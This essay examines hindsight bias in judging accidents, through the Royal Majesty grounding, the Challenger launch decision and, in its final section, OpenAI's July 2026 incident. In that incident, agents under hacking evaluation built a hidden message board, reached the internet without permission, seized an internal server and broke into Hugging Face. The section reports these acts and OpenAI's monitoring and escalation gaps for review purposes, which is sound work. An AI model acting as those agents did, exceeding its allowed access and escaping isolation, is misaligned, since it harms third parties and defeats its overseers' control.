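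Dekker concedes that any reconstruction is an approximation, and he wants investigators to document each step so that others can check it. He supports the method with examples from accident reports, not with an experiment showing that investigators who use it judge more accurately. An investigator determined to find good reasons for an action, or faults in it, can probably find them.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty as a list of missed cues

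The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island and 17 miles west of its planned route. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

In its report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to a cable that separated from the ship's GPS antenna about an hour after departure. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using speed and compass heading. The estimate did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways, but the autopilot treated it as a satellite position and steered by it.

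The crew then missed one cue after another:

| Time | Cue | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| From about 13:00 on 9 June | The GPS receiver displayed "SOL" and "DR", which meant that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning | None of the officers noticed for about 33 hours |
| Throughout the voyage | Loran-C, a separate navigation system based on radio signals from land, was available | Nobody compared the two systems carefully |
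| Last 40 minutes or so | The water became shallow enough to set off the depth alarm at its usual setting of 3 metres | Somebody had left the alarm at 0, the setting for harbours |
| 19:20 on 10 June | A radar target passed where the crew expected the first buoy of the Boston shipping lanes | The chief officer did not confirm by eye which buoy it was |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
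| 20:42 to 20:46 | Two fishing boats tried to call a "cruise boat" that was in the wrong place | Nobody on the ship answered them |
| By 21:45 | The second buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the ship's master that he had seen it |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer did nothing |

The NTSB concluded that the lights, the missing buoy and the discoloured water should have made the second officer check the ship's position by every available means. He was using the radar at a range of 6 miles, and at 12 miles it would have shown Nantucket.

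In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the design of the bridge equipment and the cruise line's failure to train its officers to use it, as well as the officers themselves. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* made the opposite complaint to Dekker's, that the NTSB had dwelt on automation and barely mentioned basic navigation.

### The same voyage as the watch officers saw it

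Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, retell the voyage from the bridge officers' point of view. The receiver lost its signal around the time the harbour pilot was leaving the ship, a busy and risky operation. Its alarm sounded like the chirp of a wristwatch and lasted less than a second, and the receiver stood behind a curtain on the chart table at the back of the bridge. Its "SOL" and "DR" messages were about one-sixth the size of the position figures, which looked the same as always. The officers came to the table every hour to read those figures and mark the position on the chart. The receiver also had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

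The officers had also learned to expect a clear sign when the GPS failed. On earlier voyages, short losses of signal had made the map on the radar screen jump about. They had usually also set off a loud alarm, which sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. This time, both estimates used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed even though both were wrong. The map therefore stayed steady and no alarm sounded. The ship drifted sideways only about half a mile in each hour, while it travelled 14 to 19 miles forward.

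On the afternoon of 10 June, the chief officer worked out that the ship would reach the first buoy at about 19:15. A radar target appeared at the time, bearing and distance he expected, matched the buoy's plotted position on the screen, and passed the ship at 19:20. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself, but he took the radar match as confirmation that the ship was on course. The NTSB believes the target was a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, and that the match was probably a coincidence.

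When the second officer took over at 20:00, he had no reason to doubt a colleague who had worked on the ship for most of the past three years. He reduced the radar range to 6 miles, which Lützhöft and Dekker describe as normal practice near a coast because it makes nearby dangers easier to see. The fishing boats' calls gave a position about 17 miles from where he believed he was. Even the NTSB thought it reasonable that he did not answer, because the calls did not sound urgent and the fishermen were also talking to each other in Portuguese. The master came to the bridge soon after the lookouts reported the lights, but nobody told him about them. He looked at the chart and the radar map and left without correcting anything. The second officer could have taken this as a successful inspection, but the chart and the map both depended on the faulty GPS data.

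Lützhöft and Dekker conclude that the officers missed the warnings because nothing looked like a warning to them. This is convincing for the GPS display, because the evidence for the small letters, the brief chirp and the silent alarm does not depend on anyone's testimony, and four qualified people overlooked the same message.

Other parts of the story depend on what the officers said afterwards. The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. But the ship was already about 14 miles off its route at 17:00 if it drifted at a steady rate, and the NTSB found no sign that Loran-C was faulty. He probably misremembered the comparison or never made it. An investigator who relied on his account would describe a check that the records contradict.

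Lützhöft and Dekker are least convincing about the second buoy. They suggest that the buoy represented a place on the route to the second officer, so reporting it "may have amounted to the same thing" as reporting that the ship had passed that place. The second officer testified that he told the master he had seen the buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and because the radar might have missed it. The NTSB found that he had deliberately misinformed the master.

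Dekker's distinction between available and observed data counts against the second officer, because he noticed that the buoy was missing. On earlier trips he had found the buoys both by eye and by radar. Instructions that the crew had posted on the bridge before the voyage required him to call the master if a navigation mark did not appear on time, so investigators did not have to search the files for that rule after the accident. The master's question could have exposed the faulty map, but the second officer relied on the map to answer it. He had been standing watches alone for only three weeks, on his first ship with this kind of equipment, which may explain why he trusted it so much but does not justify the false report.

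### Explaining an action and excusing it

Dekker writes that what people do makes sense to them, because "otherwise they would not do it". Taken literally, this applies to both a drunk driver and a careful pilot, so it cannot separate recklessness from honest error. Woods and Cook avoid this problem by judging rationality from the person's own point of view, which leaves open whether the action met any outside standard. An investigator can therefore explain the second officer's false report without approving of it.

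*The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* advises investigators that they have not finished if their explanation still relies on negligence or complacency. This is good advice for a reviewer tempted to stop at "the clerk was careless". But it assumes that a better explanation always exists, whereas people sometimes know about a danger and go ahead anyway. Some dangers are also well known before the harm, as when engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

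Local rationality could also excuse the managers. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) opens with a parable about an operator who enters the wrong number and blows up a machine. Some "enlightened people" instead blame the managers and designers, who reply that they did not know what would happen and had deadlines and budgets to meet. A small voice reminds the critics that they have the benefit of hindsight, and they have no good answer.

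The same excuses can be made in the Royal Majesty case. The autopilot's designers did not expect a device that identified itself as a GPS receiver to send anything but satellite positions. The cruise line bought no simulator training, and no regulation required it to. If the inquiry had stopped at these reasons, nobody would have had to change anything. The NTSB instead asked who could prevent the next grounding. It recommended alarms that continue until somebody turns them off, autopilots that compare several position receivers, and formal training for officers.

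The sociologist Andrew Hopkins takes a similar approach to prevention. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), he defends the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which compares a system's defences to slices of cheese with holes in them. An accident happens only when every defence fails, so each failure is a cause without which the accident would not have happened. Any accident has endless causes of this kind, such as the victim coming to work that day, and Hopkins recommends choosing the ones that somebody can control.

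This makes counterfactuals the main tool of prevention. Dekker distrusts them as explanations but also accepts them as a way to find precautions, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. A list of ways the crew could have avoided the shoal is much more useful for deciding which alarm to connect than for deciding how much the second officer is to blame.

### Just culture and the substitution test

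Just culture is an approach to safety that separates honest error from culpable conduct, so that people report mistakes but can still be punished for recklessness. One way to separate the two is the substitution test, which Reason included in a chart of questions in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. The test is whether another person with similar training and experience would have acted differently in the same situation, as it appeared at the time. If the other person probably would not have, there is little point in blaming the individual.

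The substitution test works well for the Royal Majesty's GPS display. Each watch officer overlooked the same letters as the last, so replacing any of them with a similar officer would probably not have helped. The second officer's false report is different under Reason's chart. Before applying the substitution test, an investigator using the chart considers whether the person knowingly broke a rule that was available, workable, clear and correct. The rule about calling the master seems to meet all four conditions.

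Fischhoff's guessing experiment suggests that hindsight can distort the substitution test when reviewers only imagine what another person would have done. A company should therefore put the test to real colleagues who don't know about the theft.

Even a real substitution test excuses a bad habit if most people share it. In a hospital where most doctors skip washing their hands, a doctor who skips it too would pass the test. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two American patient-safety experts, argued in *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (2009) that medicine needed penalties alongside its "no blame" approach to error. According to Claims Journal's *Preventing Medical Errors* (2009), they based their case on an estimated 100,000 deaths a year in the United States from infections that patients catch during treatment. They proposed penalties for four common and avoidable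 errors, including persistent failure to wash hands. In *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (2009), Wachter predicted that a better balance between "no blame" and individual accountability would save lives.

Their proposal is less open to hindsight than an ordinary accident review, because a hospital can penalise persistent failure to wash hands whether or not a patient falls ill. Everyone knows the rule beforehand, and inspectors can watch for breaches during normal work. The company could do the same by requiring a phone call for every changed bank account and checking a random sample of payments. It could then discipline a clerk who repeatedly skipped the call, even if all of that clerk's invoices had been genuine. It could not fairly apply the new rule to the payment that prompted the change.

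In *Just Culture* (first published in 2007), Dekker replies that somebody has to draw the line between honest error and recklessness, because it is not a fact that an investigator discovers. That person usually draws it after the harm and may have an interest in where it falls. Dekker therefore asks who draws the line and whether the people it affects trust that person. In later editions, he recommends asking who has been hurt, what they need and who is responsible for providing it, before asking which rule somebody broke.

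The Royal Majesty accident supports part of this argument. The cruise line, which had bought no simulator training, dismissed the second officer afterward. Investigators learned about the fishing boats' calls only after their hearing, when they could no longer question him in the United States. They never established whether he had heard the calls. A dismissal can therefore deprive an inquiry of a witness, even if the person deserved it.

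Dekker's objection has less force against rules that an organisation sets and enforces before anything goes wrong. The rule-writers' interests still matter, but the rules are written and enforced without knowledge of the outcome. If managers wrote a rule that clerks had no time to follow, regular checks on ordinary payments would show that most clerks were breaking it. The managers would then have to change the rule or the workload.

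Some evidence suggests that people report more mistakes when reports are confidential and go unpunished. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that let air traffic controllers report most of their mistakes confidentially and without penalty. Reports to the Danish air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Denmark is one small country and there was no comparison group, but the increase is too large to be explained by chance. The Danish change did not test whether Dekker's method of investigation works better than others.

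It is harder to show that just culture leads to fewer accidents. Serious accidents are rare, and organisations that adopt just culture often change their equipment and training at the same time. An increase in reports doesn't prove it either, because a report helps only if it leads to a useful response. The Royal Majesty's officers, for example, had complained that the radar map jumped, so in February 1995 the company moved the GPS antenna. The complaints nearly ceased, but the antenna's cable now ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked, and it came loose four months later.

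## The Challenger launch decision before and after the explosion

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had recorded doubts about the part that failed in memos, test reports and charts going back to 1977. Because those papers are dated, a reviewer can compare what people feared before the accident with what seemed obvious later.

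Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, sealed each joint between segments, which engineers called a field joint. Putty inside the joint shielded the rings from hot gas. On Challenger, gas leaked through a field joint in the right-hand booster. On earlier flights, gas had sometimes eroded a ring by burning material off it, and had sometimes got past a ring that had not sealed in time, which engineers called blow-by. Blow-by was more dangerous because a ring burns away much faster while gas is flowing around it.

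### The night of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, learned that the night would be exceptionally cold. Forecasters expected 22°F (−6°C) before dawn and about 26°F (−3°C) at 9:38, the planned launch time. The coldest previous launch had been in January 1985, when the O-rings were at about 53°F (12°C) by the company's calculation.

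At 8:45 that evening the engineers began a teleconference with managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster programme. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the boosters from the January 1985 flight, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had found jet-black grease between the rings of two joints. He took this as a sign that cold made the rings too stiff to seal quickly. In a laboratory test that supported his view, Thiokol squeezed a ring between metal plates, then moved them apart at about the speed at which a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. During the teleconference, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.

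The NASA managers had some reasonable objections. Somebody pointed out that blow-by had also occurred on a flight in October 1985, with the rings at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the blow-by on that flight had left much less soot, but when the managers asked him to put a number on his concern, he could not. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, cited two tests in which rings had sealed at 30°F, although the apparatus was not a real joint. Boosters fired on the ground in the 40s Fahrenheit had shown no damage, but technicians had smoothed their putty by hand beforehand.

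George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. According to Boisjoly, a Thiokol executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation over the objections of Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson. Thiokol sent NASA a fax describing the temperature data as inconclusive. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the senior officials above Mulloy in the launch decision, did not hear about the argument before the launch.

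Much of this account comes from testimony that people gave after the explosion, when their memories of their own doubts may have changed. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F limit. He may be right, but he already knew about the explosion when he guessed what he would have done. The charts and the fax are more reliable evidence because they date from the night before the launch.

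Lund testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed, and that Thiokol had tried and failed to prove that the booster would not work. Nobody could have met that standard. Five of Challenger's joints did not fail, as Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out, so a "proof" that cold would make them all fail would have been wrong about those five.

### The flights missing from the charts

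Thiokol's charts let people compare only two earlier flights by ring temperature, the ones at 53°F and 75°F. Gas had damaged a field joint on seven flights, but including the other five would not have settled the argument, because the seven show no clear trend with temperature. The 75°F flight gives a plot of the seven a misleading U shape. In *Challenger*, Cherry asks whether people would have read that plot correctly if the 75°F flight had had one damaged ring instead of two.

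The link between cold and joint damage is clear when flights without damage are included. The commission plotted every flight and found field-joint damage on all those at 63°F or below, compared with 3 of 20 at 66°F or above. The boosters from one of those 20 sank before they could be inspected, so the rate should be 3 of 19. Reviewers need the base rate both here and in medical cases, because leaving out the undamaged flights hid the danger, whereas leaving out healthy patients' X-rays makes a missed tumour look more obvious than it was.

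| Temperature of the joints at launch | Flights inspected | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights with damage to a field or nozzle joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 | 10 |

If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that all four of the coldest flights were among the seven with field-joint damage would be about 1 in 250. The last column also counts damage to the nozzle joints, which had a different design and were damaged more often. By that count, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would have damage is about 1 in 9, which is much weaker evidence of a link with temperature.

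The case for a temperature effect therefore depends on counting only field joints. A reviewer who knows that a field joint failed will naturally count only those, but the choice was also reasonable before the launch. In a memo of 31 July 1985, Boisjoly had asked for a team to work on the seals "with the field joint having the number one priority".

A change in leak testing was a rival explanation for the damage. From February 1984, technicians tested the field joints with air at 200 pounds per square inch instead of 50 or 100, and the higher pressure could open holes in the putty that let gas reach the rings. Field-joint damage occurred on one of the eight flights inspected before the change and on six of the 15 after it. All four cold flights were among those 15. But damage occurred on all four of them and on only two of the other 11, which were warm, so the pressure cannot explain the whole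 pattern.

### How large the risk was

The four cold flights had all landed safely despite ring damage. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the earlier flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure. Their estimate was at least 13% at 31°F (−1°C), the temperature of Challenger's joints at launch, compared with about 2% at 60°F (16°C).

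Their method was logistic regression, which finds the curve that best relates the odds of an event to something measurable, such as temperature. A closely similar analysis in the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) sets out the chain of events that would destroy a shuttle:

| Step at any one joint | Estimated chance | Basis |
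|---|---|---|
| Gas erodes the first ring at 31°F | 95% | A curve fitted to 23 flights |
| Gas then gets past that ring | 29% | 7 of 24 eroded rings |
| Gas then erodes the backup ring | 29% | 2 of 7 cases |
| The backup ring then fails | Unknown | It had never happened |

The chances multiply along the chain, and any of the boosters' six field joints could fail. The result depends heavily on the last step, the failure of an eroded backup ring, for which there were no data. These figures give about a 5% chance of disaster if the ring fails 10% of the time, 13% if it fails 30% of the time, and 39% if it always fails.

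The first figure is uncertain too. The coldest earlier launch was 22 degrees warmer than Challenger's, so the analysts had to extend their curve far beyond the data. The committee gave a range of 50% to 100% for erosion at each joint. It also assumed the six joints fail or hold independently, although they share the same weather and batch of putty. It found that leak-check pressure had no significant effect once temperature was in the model.

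The analysts in these retrospective studies knew which part to examine, but the people on the teleconference had already been arguing about that part and that temperature, so the question did not come from hindsight. At an estimated risk of 13%, Challenger would probably have survived and nobody would have investigated the launch, but the decision would have been just as bad. Delaying the launch until it was 60°F would have cut the risk by about 11 percentage points, or roughly 0.8 expected deaths with seven people aboard.

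### Whether the engineers should have drawn the chart

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. The engineers had sent NASA 13 charts, but none showed damage against temperature for all the flights. Tufte drew that chart, with a single score for the damage on each flight, and wrote that with it "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". AskTog's *Tog on Software Design* goes further and claims that Tufte's slide would have saved the astronauts.

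Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that Tufte had judged the engineers using information they lacked. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, so his side of the argument needs checking against other records.

The strongest point in the engineers' defence is that they had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two earlier flights, at 53°F and 75°F. According to Robison and colleagues, Boisjoly asked in September 1985 for the air temperatures at every launch and never received them. Even with those, the engineers would have needed each shuttle's history on the launch pad to work out the ring temperatures, and they had about six hours between hearing the forecast and starting the teleconference. In Dekker's terms, the data were available but the engineers could not observe them. NASA and Thiokol have a weaker excuse, because they had had a year since the 53°F flight and the commission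 found that neither had analysed the flight history.

Tufte's score combined erosion, heating and blow-by, whereas the engineers feared blow-by. This is a fair correction, but it helps the engineers less than it seems to, because the commission's table shows field-joint blow-by on only two earlier flights, at 53°F and 75°F. A plot of blow-by alone would have shown just those two flights, and NASA had already raised the warmer one as a counterexample. The flights differed in the amount of soot, which Boisjoly tried to convey with photographs. Robison and colleagues concede that two cases are weak grounds for a general rule, but they think it prudent to avoid a risk on such evidence.

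They also accuse Tufte, probably wrongly, of plotting air temperatures for most flights and ring temperatures for two. The commission distinguished measured air temperatures from calculated joint temperatures, and its 1986 report lists a joint temperature for every flight. Tufte labelled his axis as the temperature of the field joints, so he could have used that list.

Tufte is right that a comparison of two flights was easy to attack and that the undamaged flights were the missing evidence. We can't know whether his chart would have stopped the launch. The managers said they went ahead because the temperature data were inconclusive, and the chart would have countered that reason. But they had already heard the engineers' clear recommendation not to launch and found reasons to overrule it. The chart looks unanswerable to readers who know about the explosion, but that night it might have led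 to a discussion of leak checks and nozzle joints.

### How damage came to seem acceptable

The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had failed to recognise a design fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Feynman compared accepting the risk to Russian roulette, in which each survival seems to justify another turn. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, summarises the commission's view as being that managers knew or should have known about the hazard and so failed to prevent "a predictable accident".

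The sociologist Diane Vaughan told the story forwards in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers and managers had mostly followed their organisations' rules, and that each decision to accept some damage looked normal when they made it. She called the process the normalisation of deviance. The history of the seals shows how it worked:

- In November 1981, gas eroded a ring on the second shuttle flight to a depth of 0.053 inches. The engineers blamed a flaw in the putty at that spot.
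- After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that it could never exceed 0.090 inches. A ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA flew on.
- After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol noted that the temperature change had been the worst in Florida's history. It warned that the next flight could behave in the same way, but called the condition acceptable.
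- In June 1985, engineers found that a nozzle ring from an April flight had eroded by 0.171 inches and had never sealed. They blamed a leak check that was too weak and raised the pressure.

Each step was supported by a cause, a test or a remedy, and a reader who follows the steps in order can see why capable people kept flying the shuttle. Robison and colleagues also point out that seeing the damage after each flight is different from seeing all of it at once.

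Vaughan's account fits the early years better than the summer of 1985. The 0.171 inches of erosion was nearly twice the depth that Thiokol had called the maximum. Mulloy told the commission that the limit applied only to rings that had sealed, and this one had not. But Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, observed that if the analysis was wrong about the nozzle joint, it was at least suspect for the field joint. That criticism does not rely on hindsight, because the failed prediction was on record seven months before the explosion. Mulloy responded by placing a formal constraint on further launches, but he waived it for six consecutive flights before Challenger, and senior NASA officials did not know about the constraint.

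One of the commission's findings is more open to hindsight. On 19 August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a full history of the damage. The commission judged that this briefing was detailed enough to require a remedy before the next flight. The briefing's conclusion, which headquarters accepted, was that it was safe to continue flying if the joints passed a leak check and met other conditions. The commission and the 1985 officials judged the same information differently, much as radiologists did when they read the same mammograms with and without the diagnosis. Hindsight does not fully explain the difference, though, because the officials also had a schedule to keep.

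### Warnings written before the accident

Hindsight cannot have produced a document that somebody wrote before the accident. The commission found several:

| Date | Warning | Did it mention cold? |
|---|---|---|
| October 1977 | Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that the joint could open and leak, and called leaving it unchanged unacceptable | No |
| January 1978 | A memo from Marshall's solid rocket motor branch warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure" | No |
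| February 1985 | Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely, but called the condition acceptable | Yes |
| 31 July 1985 | Boisjoly wrote to Lund that a field-joint failure could cause "loss of human life" | No |
| 9 August 1985 | Thiokol reported to Marshall that the rings recovered their shape more slowly in the cold | Yes |
| 27 January 1986 | Thiokol's charts recommended against launching below 53°F | Yes |

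Boisjoly's memo, the best known of the documents, shows that a competent engineer foresaw a fatal leak six months ahead. Because it concerned the joint at any temperature, it does not show that he foresaw a particular danger in cold weather. Five shuttles flew and landed safely between the memo and Challenger's launch. The evidence that people could have foreseen the danger of launching on that particular morning comes from the other papers that mention cold, above all the charts from the night before.

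The warnings also did not reach everyone. The February 1985 analysis was 18 pages long when it went to managers at Marshall, but it had been cut to one page that did not mention temperature by the time it reached NASA's top review. Foreseeability therefore must be judged separately for each person. Mulloy had seen the evidence about cold and heard the engineers object to the launch. Aldrich had not heard about the objections, so the explosion was much less foreseeable to him, although he could still be asked why such matters did not reach him through his reporting system.

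A dated warning does not by itself show that managers should have foreseen a disaster, because somebody can find one after almost any disaster. In a large programme, engineers may write many alarming memos about parts that never fail. The commission traced the warnings about one joint, which cannot show how many equally strong warnings about other parts came to nothing. If engineers had written 200 such memos and only Boisjoly's had come true, his would have been weak evidence of what was coming, however prophetic it reads now. If they had written only three, managers would have had little excuse for treating his as routine.

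A reviewer should therefore search for warnings that predate the harm and then count the similar ones that were not followed by harm. Which warnings count as similar depends on how specific the original was. A warning that the seals might leak would have applied to every flight. The warning of 27 January specified a part, a mechanism and a temperature limit. NASA had never launched a shuttle below that limit, so there were no harmless launches in such cold for comparison. The four flights closest to those conditions had all come back with damaged field joints.

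The clerk in the payment case does better on this test. The warning about the changed bank account came before the theft, but 39 identical warnings had been false alarms. The reviewer's opinion should change if the search also finds a message from the supplier that morning saying its bank details had not changed. That message would be far more specific than the automatic warning, and the reviewer would need to count how many messages like it had preceded genuine payments.

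## Alerts at OpenAI before the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private code and data. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. Its staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, so a reviewer can use the same test as for the Challenger memos and compare the warnings that came before the harm with the number of similar warnings that no harm followed.

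### What OpenAI's staff saw at the time

Many of the agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, describes four occasions when staff noticed something wrong.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
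|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when OpenAI had not allowed it | OpenAI has not said what the team did. Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A security tool reported a port sweep, which is a search for machines that accept connections. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and moving through the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
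| 4 to 7 July | A shared server that supplied agents with software failed under their activity. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool reported unusual account activity | Responders began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

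Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. Whoever made the inquiry probably did not yet suspect the company's own agents.

People who read OpenAI's whole report know much more than the staff did. The report ends with a table of key technical events, which has 21 entries before 8 July. Nineteen of them record what the agents did, which OpenAI largely reconstructed afterwards, and two record what responders did. The table omits the observation in late May and the alert of 27 June, but it shows that agents took administrator control of the server on 26 June. Responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, so a reviewer who accuses the on-call staff of tolerating a server takeover wrongly assumes they knew about it at the time.

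Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known all the relevant facts. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that it existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that the company discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July, which would mean that OpenAI closed the board deliberately and then restarted the tests knowing what the agents had been doing. OpenAI later said that rebuilding the server erased the board as a side effect. This later account puts less blame on the leaders but not on the company, because some employees had already known about the board for eight days.

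Outsiders cannot yet settle which account is right. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings as OpenAI's adviser. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was more independent. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. But they studied mainly what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents and the company's own investigation. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false entries, so even the record of the agents' actions was not fully reliable.

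The people who received the alerts had much else to monitor. Four people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, each producing enormous amounts of data, and that employees struggle to monitor them all in real time.

Hugging Face also had an alert that led to no action at first, but its staff had no chance to misjudge it. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), the company's security software combined the first signs into a coherent picture of an attack but did not rate the alert as critical enough to notify the on-call team. At OpenAI, by contrast, people looked at the June alert, identified its source and decided that the test could go on.

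### "With the benefit of hindsight"

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals *could* have triggered an earlier response. In a blog post summarising the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that they *should* have.

Saying that staff "should" have responded sooner is a criticism, while saying that they "could" have is compatible with everybody having behaved sensibly. "Should" fits badly with "hindsight" because it implies that what staff knew at the time was enough, without knowledge of the break-in. OpenAI also conceded, without referring to hindsight, that weaknesses in how it responded to early warning signs and escalated them had contributed to the incident.

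Journalists quoted the milder wording but drew harsher conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) begins by saying that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stressed that OpenAI did not know about the break-in for a week. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, attributes a claim about prevention to OpenAI, which had written only of an earlier response. OpenAI did respond on 5 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

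"Missed" is also the wrong word for most of these signals, because OpenAI's staff noticed the message board in May, investigated the alert in June and found the server takeover in July. A louder alarm might have saved the officers of the Royal Majesty, who overlooked the letters on their GPS display, but it would not have changed what OpenAI's staff concluded. The staff needed better rules about whom to tell and when to stop.

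A company can also use hindsight as an excuse. If it describes every early signal as clear only in retrospect, nobody is held responsible. One way to test the excuse is to look for decisions that a reviewer could criticise without knowing about the break-in, and there are at least three.

The earliest concerns the observation in late May. OpenAI had forbidden internet access in some of its training runs, and it lists unauthorised outbound network activity among the risks that its controls were meant to prevent. The team therefore saw those controls fail. People can report a breach of an existing rule without predicting what it will lead to. OpenAI hasn't said whether the team reported this breach, or to whom.

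OpenAI had also decided not to monitor these tests as it monitored other work. Before the incident, it used software to read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of models in many of its main training runs, but not in the ExploitGym tests. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI employee who gave the same account, saying that models under evaluation run on a separate system that the company does not monitor by default. The fairest standard here is OpenAI's own earlier practice. If it was worth reading the reasoning of agents that write code, it was presumably worth reading the reasoning of agents that practise hacking with their usual safeguards switched off. The reasoning in a hacking test may look like an attack in every run, so a monitor might have raised alarms constantly. But without monitoring, the safety of the tests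 depended almost entirely on isolation, which the May observation had already called into question.

The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to excuse and to judge fairly. By then responders had confirmed that agents in a test had taken over an internal server. They closed the route the agents had used, and OpenAI resumed the tests within two days. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, so a quick check would have suggested that the repair had worked. It was already clear that the agents could break out, but only hindsight shows that they would find another way within a day. Shuttle engineers likewise explained each instance of damage, fixed the cause they had found and flew again. A reviewer can reasonably ask what evidence OpenAI had that the route it closed was the only one, and who had the authority to approve the restart. OpenAI now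 says that it will define who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the authority to approve a restart was unclear in July.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that these "escapes" were foreseeable. They say words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" draw attention to the models and away from the managers who set the agents' goals and limits. They think investigators should treat the incident as an ordinary failure of technical and operational safeguards, and start with the company's decisions.

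They support this with a timeline that contains an error. Under 27 June, it lists about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. Those figures come from Wijk and colleagues, who date them to between the evening of 8 July and 13 July. They also describe a different board, because OpenAI had erased the June one when it rebuilt the server. OpenAI has not published how many messages the June board held. The mistake makes the on-call staff look much worse, since a reader will picture them scrolling through 70,000 messages and deciding to carry on. People in the experiments made a similar mistake when they remembered the sequence of their growing confidence correctly but placed it too early.

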